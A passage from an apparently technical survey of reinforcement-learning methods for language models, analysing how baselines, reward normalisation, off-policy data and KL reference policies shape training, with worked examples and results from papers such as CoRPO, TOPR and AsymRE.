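Unlike a change of baseline, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the goal of training. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) work out the objective behind many such methods. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. With Dr. GRPO, RLOO or any constant baseline, training raises the average of $p$ over all prompts, up to a constant factor. When rewards are 1 or 0, their standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it makes training raise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead. A small improvement on a prompt the model solves 1% or 99% of the time then counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time.

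GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can reverse the ranking of two models. A model that solves one prompt 62% of the time and never solves the other has an average success rate of 31%. A model that solves both 30% of the time has a lower average but scores 1.16 on the GRPO objective, while the first model scores 0.91. A model that solved every prompt perfectly would be best under both objectives, so the division matters when improving on one prompt makes a model worse on another.

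When all the answers in a group get the same reward, whether they are all right, all wrong or, as in the earlier case, all abstentions, the model learns nothing from the group because every reward equals the mean. The standard deviation is also zero, and *One Offset, Two Directions* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantages there to zero. With eight answers per prompt, this happens in 10% of groups if the model's success rate is 25%, and in 66% if it is 5%. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, these groups don't reduce the average update, because the mixed groups supply all of it. But mixed groups are rare on the hardest prompts, so the model can go a long time without an update from them.

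Zhou and colleagues also tested whether using one mean per group as the baseline is too crude. They had the model write 32 answers to each prompt, eight for each of four solution strategies, and moved the baseline for each strategy towards or away from that strategy's own mean. On Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 65.6% with the common mean, 66.4% with baselines moved towards the strategy means and 69.1% with baselines moved away. Ordinary GRPO without strategies reached 66.8%. Since shifts in opposite directions both helped a little, the baseline's exact position probably mattered little here.

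### When the least bad answer counts as good

With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer can never score above the group mean, but it can if failures earn different rewards. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. A clear correct verdict earned 1, a hesitant correct one 0.5, a wrong verdict or a tie −1, and a confidently wrong verdict −2. In one of their examples, the model preferred the wrong solution and got −1. The group mean was −1.125, so the advantage was +0.125 and training made the wrong verdict more likely. A group has this mean if, for instance, seven answers score −1 and one scores −2, in which case GRPO reinforces seven failures. In one batch early in training, 18% of all answers were failures with positive advantages.

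These updates are correct on average, since the reward scale ranks −1 above −2 and training moves probability from the worse failures to the milder ones. But while the group contains no right answers, training concentrates probability on mildly wrong ones, much as it did on the middle answer in the three-answer problem.

CoRPO, Garg and colleagues' method, keeps the group mean but never lets the baseline fall below a minimum reward for a correct answer:

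$$b=\max\big(R_{\min},\ \bar R\big)$$

Setting $R_{\min}$ to 0 separates right verdicts from wrong ones and gives the mistaken verdict in the example an advantage of −1. The group mean supplied the baseline for only about 30% of answers early in training, but for 80% by the end. The model therefore learns mainly from its failures at first, and later from differences in quality between right answers. For large groups, the baseline is nearly constant for each prompt, so it leaves the average update almost unchanged, though it does change the course of training.

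Garg and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B on coding problems and one on mathematics, and tested each on both.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO, average accuracy | CoRPO, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did worse than GRPO on the kind of problem used in training and better on the other kind. The paper presents this as better generalisation, but the gain on coding after training on mathematics is too small to mean much. GRPO may settle too early. On hard coding problems, its pass@16 fell from 87.0% halfway through training to 81.7% at the end, while CoRPO's rose from 75.6% to 80.9%.

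The minimum reward is an absolute zero point, like the one harm labels provide, and has the same weakness. It works only if a given reward means the same thing for every prompt. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the threshold is an open question when the rewards are poorly calibrated, which is also when the method is most useful.

Scoring answers relative to their group can magnify a small reward for something other than correctness. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a short answer gets a bonus of 0.01. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, the bonus is negligible. But if all eight are wrong and four of them are short, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.005. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the short wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Right and wrong answers get these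 same advantages in an evenly split group. On prompts that the model can't solve, training therefore rewards only brevity, and the model may learn to give up quickly.

When all eight answers are right, the same effect teaches the model to be brief, which the developer presumably wants. The baseline determines which answers the update favours, and dividing by the standard deviation turns a tiny preference into a large one. Dr. GRPO uses the same baseline but skips the division, so its advantages in the all-wrong group would be +0.005 and −0.005, a hundredth of those for correctness in the evenly split group.

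### Learning only from failures or only from successes

An answer whose reward equals the baseline gets no weight. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the model therefore learns only from its successes with a constant baseline of 0, and only from its failures with a baseline of 1. By the proof above, the two baselines give the same average update. If the model is right 25% of the time in the two-answer problem, the average update is 0.25 × 0.75α = 0.1875α with a baseline of 0 and 0.75 × 0.25α = 0.1875α with a baseline of 1.

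Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the choice of baseline matters. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems and measured its single-answer accuracy and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
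|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

With one attempt per problem, the methods perform similarly. With 256 attempts, the model trained only on successes solves fewer problems than it did before training, while the one trained only on failures solves no fewer. The methods differ on AIME by only one to four problems out of 30, so the MATH results are more reliable. The method in the last row, which weights successes by 0.1 and failures by −1, is equivalent to using a constant baseline of 0.91, up to a scaling factor.

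Zhu and colleagues explain the result token by token. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and picks the most likely one. If the answer is wrong, the update lowers that token's logit (the score from which the model computes its probability) by 0.4α and raises the other two by 0.3α and 0.1α, in proportion to their probabilities. If the answer is right, the update does the reverse, lowering the alternatives' logits even if one of them also leads to a right answer. Learning from successes therefore narrows the range of answers the model gives, while learning from failures helps preserve it. Learning from failures also stops automatically once the model no longer makes the mistake.

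In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the group mean in GRPO with constant baselines of 0 and 1 and trained on science problems. Both versions did about as well as the ordinary group mean, whether trained on 8 problems or 1,024. Rahman and colleagues note that the proof predicts this result.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Rahman and colleagues compared accuracy with a single attempt, where Zhu and colleagues also found little difference. The benefit of learning from failures appeared mainly with many attempts, and even then not for every model. On Qwen3-4B, training only on failures gave 94.0% on MATH with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. Training only on successes again did badly.

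Rahman and colleagues suggest that the subject matter and details of the training program may also contribute. Their training was strictly on-policy, whereas Zhu and colleagues collected answers to 1,024 prompts at a time and used them in batches of 256, which implies four update steps per collection. The later steps were therefore slightly off-policy, and the proof no longer held exactly. Many programs also clip updates, ignoring an answer once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion. Clipping can bias the average, and Rahman and colleagues' set-up largely avoids it.

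Decugis and colleagues analyse another possible reason, the Adam optimiser. Suppose every answer fails, the baseline is 1, and a useless token has a probability of 0.01%. Each time the model picks another token, the update raises the useless token's logit by 0.0001α. When the model picks the useless token, the update lowers its logit by 0.9999α. The average change is zero, as the proof requires, but in a typical stretch of training the model never picks the token, so its logit only rises. With plain gradient steps this rise would be negligible. Adam enlarges small, steady gradients until they move the parameters about as far as large ones, so thousands of unlikely tokens rise together. Training only on successes pushes them all down. When the baseline is the group mean, the advantages add up to zero and these pushes cancel.

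To test this, Decugis and colleagues kept the group mean but varied the weight on failures. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a low weight made the entropy collapse, meaning the model concentrated its probability on a few continuations. Too high a weight raised the entropy but eventually blocked learning, because the updates mostly pushed all unlikely tokens in the same way. They also found that higher entropy did not go with more varied solutions, which weakens the argument that failures help by keeping entropy high. However, extra weight on failures also changes the objective, so the test does not isolate the effect of the zero point. Doubling the weight makes an improvement on a prompt the model nearly always solves count almost twice as much as the same improvement on a prompt it hardly ever solves.

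Other researchers have had good results from discarding failures. When the first few attempts at a prompt all failed, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, sampled about 20 more answers and kept only the correct ones for training, discarding over 95% of the extra answers. Their model averaged 55.1% on four benchmarks with images, compared with 54.2% for GRPO. They also reused the correct answers in later updates, so the small gain may not come from discarding the failures.

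The two findings are compatible if the effect of reinforcing a correct answer depends on how likely the model already was to give it. Reinforcing a rare answer spreads the model's probability across more answers, while reinforcing a common one concentrates it on fewer. Zhu and colleagues' starting model solved 63% of MATH problems with a single attempt, so most of its successes were answers it already gave often. Wang and colleagues kept successes only on prompts where the model rarely succeeded.

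Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with equal total weight on successes and failures, and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses. In their runs, the best multiplier for the weight on failures was two to three for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1.25 for the 32-billion-parameter model. They suggest that a smaller model's successes are more likely to rest on a few brittle patterns, which are not worth reinforcing.

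## Baselines when the samples come from another policy

The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged fails when a model trains on answers from an older or different policy. Call the policy that wrote the answers $\mu$. If the training program doesn't reweight these answers, the baseline contributes this to the average update, apart from the step size:

$$-b\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=-b\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

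The probability $\mu$ no longer cancels the denominator, so the sum is not the gradient of a constant. It is the gradient of something else. The KL divergence of $\mu$ from $\pi_\theta$ is $\sum\mu\log\mu-\sum\mu\log\pi_\theta$, and only its second part depends on $\theta$. Therefore

$$-b\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

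*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) points out that a positive baseline pushes the model away from the policy that generated the data, while a negative one pulls the model towards it. Lowering any baseline therefore adds a pull towards imitating the data. When the two policies are identical, the divergence between them is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, as in the on-policy case.

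In the example with answers A and B, worth 1 and 0, suppose the old policy gave A half the time and the current model gives it 80% of the time.

| Baseline | Average update, new samples | Average update, old samples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.16α | −0.20α |
| 0 | +0.16α | +0.10α |
| 0.5 | +0.16α | +0.25α |
| 1 | +0.16α | +0.40α |

With old samples and a baseline of −1, the average update makes the better answer, A, less likely. If training continues on the same data, the probability of A settles at 67%. With a baseline of 0, it approaches 100%.

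### Why language models train on old answers

Answers vary in length, so processors that finish early sit idle while others complete the longest ones. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, explain that developers reduce this idle time by generating answers in large batches and splitting each batch into several updates. Many systems also generate answers while the model trains, which makes the answers even older. Waiting for fresh answers can be very slow when a reward depends on running code, browsing the web or asking a person. A strictly on-policy program must also discard every answer after one update.

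Weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it would correct for the difference between the two models. But a few answers would dominate every update, because the weight is a product of per-token ratios and answers often exceed 10,000 tokens. For a 10,000-token answer, the weight is about 22,000 if the current model gives each token a probability just 0.1% higher, and about 0.00005 if each probability is 0.1% lower.

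Most programs therefore weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the ratio for the text before it. This partial correction still cancels a constant baseline on average, because the weighted probabilities of the next token add up to 1 after any given text. But the update from the rewards is still biased, and clipping disrupts the cancellation. When Lei and colleagues delayed the use of each batch by two steps, GRPO training of Qwen3-8B-Base reached much lower rewards and oscillated severely.

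The token weights may matter less than clipping does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using answers sampled from earlier versions of the model. Removing the weights made almost no difference as long as clipping was kept, but training collapsed without clipping.

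### A baseline above or below the data's average reward

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the unweighted update, which they call AsymRE, without clipping or a KL penalty. They worked out where it ends up in a simple case: the model has a separate parameter for every answer, the data stay fixed, and the program computes the exact average update. Let $\bar V$ be the average reward of the data. If the baseline is no higher than the lowest reward, the final policy is

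$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\mu(a)\,\big(r(a)-b\big)}{\bar V-b}$$

This is the old policy with each answer reweighted by its reward minus the baseline. For baselines between the lowest reward and $\bar V$, the formula also subtracts a common threshold from every numerator and replaces negative results with zero. As the baseline rises, more answers disappear from the final policy. Once it reaches $\bar V$, usually only the answer with the largest $\mu(a)(r(a)-b)$ is left, which can be a common, fairly good answer instead of a rarer, better one.

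Yao and colleagues give an example in which three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy gives them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward of the data is 0.58. Applying the formulas of Arnal and colleagues to this example gives the following final policies:

| Baseline | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19% | 68% | 13% | 0.67 |
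| 0 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.58 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

At a baseline of 0.58, the upward and downward pushes in the data have equal total weight. The average update then no longer depends on the current policy, so the parameters keep moving at a constant rate without converging. Above 0.58, the outcome depends on where training starts. At 0.9, for example, a model that starts out giving the worst answer nearly all the time will settle on that answer.

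Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, found the same threshold for a broader family of policies, including those that choose continuous actions such as a robot's movements. A stable resting point can exist if the total weight of positive advantages is larger than that of negative ones. If the two are equal, the policy generally drifts without end, and if the negative weight is larger, every resting point is unstable. The positive weight minus the negative weight is $\bar V-b$, so the positive weight is larger when the baseline is below the average reward.

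Developers normally collect new data from time to time and begin another round of training. Arnal and colleagues proved that if each round runs to its end, a baseline below the average reward never makes the policy worse from round to round. For the policy to reach the best answer eventually, the baseline must also be below a second, lower threshold. Otherwise, the first round may eliminate that answer for good. In the three-answer example this threshold is 0.4. With a baseline far below it, the policy still reaches the best answer, but more slowly. After 20 rounds, the policy gives the best answer 94% of the time with a baseline of 0 and 58% of the time with a baseline of −1.

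One test of the theory used a simulated choice between 100 options with random rewards between 0 and 1. The old policy earned 0.54 on average. Within one round, policies trained with higher baselines tended to earn more, but none earned more than about 0.89, compared with 0.999 for the best option. The trained policy kept many options when the baseline was below 0.54 and only one when it was 0.54 or higher. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps, policies with a baseline of 0.54 or more stopped improving after the first round. Policies with baselines just below 0.54 also ended with lower rewards than those with baselines of 0.5 or less, so the baseline that works best in the first round can be a poor choice for the whole run.

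For language models, Arnal and colleagues used the mean reward of a group of eight answers plus a fixed shift as the baseline. They trained 8- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They updated the model that wrote the answers only once every 250 training updates. Accuracy on the training problems tended to improve as the shift rose towards zero from below. With a shift of zero or more, accuracy on both training and test problems collapsed, sooner with larger shifts. All seven runs of the larger Llama model with an unshifted group mean collapsed, whereas a shift of −0.1 made training more stable. With that shift, the method also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though the researchers call for further tests.

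Their explanation is that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, which it might never have produced itself. In the on-policy experiments of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, learning from failures helped keep answers varied. The conditions in the off-policy experiments were extreme, since developers usually make only a few updates per batch and most programs clip. These experiments therefore show that the group mean can be unsafe with very old data and no other safeguard, but not that it is unsafe in ordinary training.

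However, the shift can reinforce wrong answers. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, the group mean is −1 and a shift of −0.1 gives each answer an advantage of +0.1, so training makes all eight slightly more likely. The value of −0.1 comes from experiments. The theory is little help in choosing the size of the shift, because the threshold for reaching the best answer depends on the rewards and frequencies of all possible answers.

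### When a KL penalty determines the baseline

A KL penalty can stop the drift. In a simplified model of the penalty, Huo and colleagues show that a stable resting point exists even when the baseline is above the average reward, if the penalty's strength exceeds $b-\bar V$. The penalty also makes it possible to derive the baseline.

Yao and colleagues start from the problem of maximising reward minus a KL penalty, with the current model as the reference policy. For the best policy $\pi^*$, the quantity

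$$r(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

is the same for every answer to a prompt. They therefore define a loss that adds up the squared differences in this quantity between all pairs of answers in a group. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so the logarithms are zero and only differences in reward remain. One gradient step on the loss is then exactly the usual update with the group mean as its baseline, up to a constant factor. Nothing in the derivation depends on who wrote the answers, which is why the paper regards such training as off-policy by nature.

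This justifies a single step, but not the policy that results from many steps. Each step uses the latest model as its reference, so the logarithms are always zero and the penalty never pulls the model back. The paper includes the three-answer example, where the group mean leads to the middle answer, as a warning that the update may not find the best policy.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, keep the reference fixed and leave the penalty in the reward. They ask which updates have the best policy as a resting point, meaning that the average update is zero there. The constant value of the expression above is the optimal soft value:

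$$V_\beta(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta}\big]$$

The soft value is also the highest expected reward, after the penalty, that any policy can achieve on the prompt. In the earlier example, the rewards are 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\beta=1$. The best policy then gives A 73% of the time, and the soft value is 0.62. Under that policy, A's reward after the penalty is $1-\log(0.73/0.5)=0.62$, and B's is $0-\log(0.27/0.5)=0.62$. If the model already matches the best policy, a baseline of 0.62 makes every advantage zero, so the update leaves the model unchanged whichever policy wrote the samples. With a baseline of 0.5, every advantage would be +0.12. If the old policy gave each answer half the time, the update would then move the model's probability of A from 73% back towards 50%.

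A program doesn't have to compute the soft value separately. At the best policy, all penalised rewards for a prompt are equal, so their group mean is the soft value, even if the group comes from an old policy. The mean must include the penalty, so this result does not apply directly to the many versions of GRPO that average the raw rewards and add the penalty elsewhere in the loss. Yao and colleagues note that a method from the developers of the Chinese model Kimi replaces the soft value with the mean raw reward, which is a good approximation if the penalty is strong. In the example, where that mean is 0.5, the soft value is 0.51 with a penalty strength of 10 but 0.93 with a strength of 0.1.

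Cao and colleagues prove that there are few alternatives among updates that multiply each answer's advantage by some weight and subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt. With a KL penalty, the best policy can be a resting point only if the baseline equals the soft value or the weights are proportional to the full probability ratio for the whole answer. Without the penalty, the weights must be proportional to that ratio for every answer in the data whose reward differs from the baseline. These conditions are not sufficient in general, but the paper shows separately that both the full ratio and the group mean of penalised rewards work.

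Violating the conditions is sometimes harmless. With two answers, no penalty and the average reward as the baseline, the parameters keep moving even when the model always gives the better answer, so the best policy doesn't count as a resting point. But the movement only favours the better answer further. With three answers, the same baseline can lead the model to a wrong answer.

The result assumes that the reference policy can produce every answer in the data and that each action has a fixed outcome. The second assumption holds when a model writes text, since each token is added to the text so far. It can fail for an agent that searches the web or talks to people, because the same action can bring different responses. The penalised rewards of the best policy are then equal only on average, and training would generally move away from that policy. When both assumptions hold, the rewards, the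 reference policy and the strength of the penalty determine the baseline, so a developer doesn't need to tune it separately.

### Lowering the baseline as a form of caution

The guarantee that this method finds a good policy from limited data requires the much stronger assumption that the data cover the answers favoured by every policy training could choose. If the old policy rarely or never gave some kind of answer, the model may overestimate the reward for that kind of answer, either because the few samples were lucky or because it generalised from other answers.

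Researchers who train on fixed data usually assume the worst about whatever the data cover poorly, an approach called pessimism. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by a constant $\delta$ has this effect. It adds $\delta$ times the gradient for imitating the data, so the model stays closer to answers the old policy gave. They prove that this is equivalent to a game against an adversary. For each policy, the adversary looks for a reward function that fits the data but makes the policy look bad compared with the old one, and training chooses the policy that does best against the adversary.

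With the shift, the data no longer have to cover every policy. The trained model does almost as well as, or better than, any policy that the data cover well. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the set of possible policies contains a certain kind of mixture of any two members, and that no policy in the set differs too much from the reference. A language model doesn't automatically meet the second assumption.

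The proof uses a shift of

$$\delta=\frac{m-1}{2m\sqrt{n}}$$

for $n$ prompts with $m$ answers each. With 10,000 prompts and eight answers, this is about 0.004. The best policy is then only approximately a resting point, but the error shrinks as the amount of data grows. The formula makes sense as a rule for how the shift should change: with four times as many prompts, half as much caution is enough. It is less useful as a recommended value, since the guarantee holds only up to an unspecified constant factor. Nor does it explain the −0.1 that worked for Arnal and colleagues, who trained without a KL penalty. A developer would still have to tune the size of the shift.

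### Letting old failures fade

A baseline low enough to guarantee stability has to be no higher than the lowest reward. With rewards of 1 and −1, that means a baseline of −1, which gives wrong answers no weight at all. Le Roux and colleagues wanted to keep learning from them. Their method, TOPR, gives right answers their full weight but multiplies the weight of a wrong answer by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},\,1\right)$$

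As the model becomes less likely to give a particular wrong answer, the ratio approaches zero and that answer stops affecting training. In tests on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the plain update improved accuracy at first, but then the model's performance collapsed and most of its answers lacked a readable result. Training only on right answers was stable but led to much lower accuracy than TOPR.

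The baseline now mainly changes the balance between right and wrong answers. If a share $p$ of the answers in the data is right, a baseline $b$ gives right answers a weight of $1-b$ and wrong ones a weight of $1+b$, before the ratio above applies. The effective share of right answers is therefore

$$\tilde p=\frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b)+(1-p)(1+b)}$$

Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline on two sets of 50,000 answers, one 10% correct and the other 50% correct. In both, accuracy peaked when the effective share was about 10–20% and fell markedly when it exceeded 50%. For the second set, this range corresponds to baselines between 0.6 and 0.8, above the average reward of 0. Using the average reward as the baseline always gives an effective share of 50%, so the best baselines were above the average in both sets. Arnal and colleagues found that baselines above the average made training collapse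 when the fading weights were not used.

Limiting the ratio to 1 gives the baseline another effect. Le Roux and colleagues derive it for a simpler method that applies the limited ratio to right and wrong answers alike. With unlimited ratios, the baseline would cancel on average. With the limit, an answer that the current model gives more often than the old one did gets too little weight, and this remains of the baseline's contribution:

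$$b\sum_{a:\,\pi_\theta>\mu}\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

A negative baseline therefore lowers the probability of answers that have become more common than in the data, as a KL penalty does, but more weakly. A positive baseline raises their probability further and makes the policy more deterministic. In the earlier example, where the model has moved from giving A 50% of the time to 80%, a baseline of −1 contributes −0.06α with the limited ratio, compared with −0.30α with no weights.

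A developer can use the formula for $\tilde p$ to find the baseline that produces a given balance, but the best balance comes from experiments. It was similar on GSM8K and the harder MATH, but both are sets of mathematics problems, and answers were rewarded only as right or wrong. A developer can also reach a given balance by selecting answers instead of shifting the baseline, which gave slightly but consistently higher accuracy. In a test with several rounds of training on GSM8K, the researchers kept only the first right answer out of 64 for each problem and filled the rest of the training set with wrong ones. The model reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% when they sampled answers uniformly.

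## The reference policy in KL-penalised training

Cao and colleagues showed that when training includes a KL penalty, the rewards, the strength of the penalty and the reference policy together determine the baseline. These three things also determine the best policy. According to the survey *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reference is typically a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In the earlier two-answer example, changing the reference changed the best policy, so this convenient choice needs justification.

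### Deriving the best policy

For each prompt $x$, the objective introduced earlier is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Training programs often estimate the penalty token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula in which the penalty for each token is $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probability under the current model and under the reference.

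Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so we can combine them:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The values in the denominator don't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$ gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

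The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and its score, $\beta\log Z(x)$, is the optimal soft value that served as a baseline for off-policy training.

Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the constant cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma.

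### A new reference is a new reward

Now replace the reference $\pi_0$ with another policy, $\pi_1$, and keep the reward the same. The numerator of the best policy becomes

$$\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}=\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r+\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training with the new reference is therefore the same as keeping the old one and adding $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ to the reward. The two objectives are equal for every policy, as long as both references give nonzero probability to the same answers. The added reward is positive for answers that the new reference makes more likely and negative for answers it makes less likely. Unlike $c(x)$, it differs between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't cancel.

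For the same answers A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| Reference's probabilities for A and B | Best policy's probabilities | Equivalent rewards with an even reference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 88% and 12% | 1 and 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 45% and 55% | 0.20 and 0.29 |

With the second reference, the best policy gives the worse answer more often than the better one. In general, the best policy favours A only if

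$$r_A-r_B>\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}$$

The right-hand side is 1.10 for the second reference, slightly more than the reward gap of 1. Lowering $\beta$ below about 0.46 would make A the favourite again.

The hidden reward can be much larger in a language model, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If one reference makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely than another does, the log-ratio for the whole answer is about 5. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in log-probability between the two answers in each of many comparisons, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference. The standard deviation of these differences was about 47, which is equivalent to 4.7 points of reward at the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1. The actual reward gaps averaged only 0.02 points. Much of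 the spread in log-probability differences probably comes from length, since each extra token lowers an answer's probability.

### The reference as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same structure, so *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior. Training approximates this posterior, because maximising $J(\pi)$ means minimising the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$.

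Korbak and colleagues argue for this reading by first considering training without a penalty. If one answer has the highest reward, the best policy gives that answer every time. They call this distribution collapse and note that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it. They accept that for translation or summarisation a developer may care mainly about the single best output, but a model that writes only one story is a poor storyteller. With a prior, answers keep their relative probabilities unless the reward distinguishes between them. For example, if the reward only rules out swearing, the posterior drops every text that contains a curse and keeps the rest in their original proportions.

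On this reading, the reference should represent what the developer believes about good answers before seeing the reward. A supervised fine-tuned model partly suits that role, since it learned from answers that people wrote or selected as examples. But it learned how common each kind of answer was, which can differ from how good it is. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people share, which a model should be able to recognise but shouldn't assert in half of its answers. If the reference asserts it half the time, the correct answer needs a reward advantage of $4.6\beta$ to reduce the error rate to 1%.

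Rafailov and colleagues also justify the penalty by the limits of the reward model, which is accurate mainly on answers like those that people compared. The supervised fine-tuned model usually wrote those answers, so penalising divergence from it keeps the trained model near answers that the reward model scores more reliably. When the model that wrote the comparison data is unavailable, they fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers so that the reference is closer to the data.

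These two justifications can lead to different choices of reference. A newer model may be a better guide to good answers, but the reward model may score its answers less accurately. When a program can check every answer exactly, the second justification no longer applies. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading gives little guidance on settings such as the size of $\beta$. It also doesn't explain an earlier finding that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

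### Several references at once

A developer who doesn't trust any one model as a prior could combine several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) argues that a single reference passes on its own quirks and leaves the knowledge in other available models unused. The paper penalises a weighted sum of the divergences from several references, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, and derives the exact best policy:

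$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\prod_i \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}$$

The product is a weighted geometric mean. In the example, weighting the table's two references equally is equivalent to using a single reference that gives A 25% of the time, and the best policy then gives A 71% of the time.

If one reference gives an answer almost no probability, the geometric mean does too, however likely the answer is under the others. This would help a developer who wanted to exclude anything that a trusted model would never write, but it is less suited to the paper's aim of drawing on more diverse models. Penalising the divergence of each reference from the policy, instead of the reverse, would replace the geometric mean with an ordinary weighted average, so an answer would need to be likely under only one reference.

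The paper's results are theoretical, so they don't show whether several references produce better models. The weights also have to be chosen and justified, since changing them changes the hidden reward just as changing a single reference does.

### References that move

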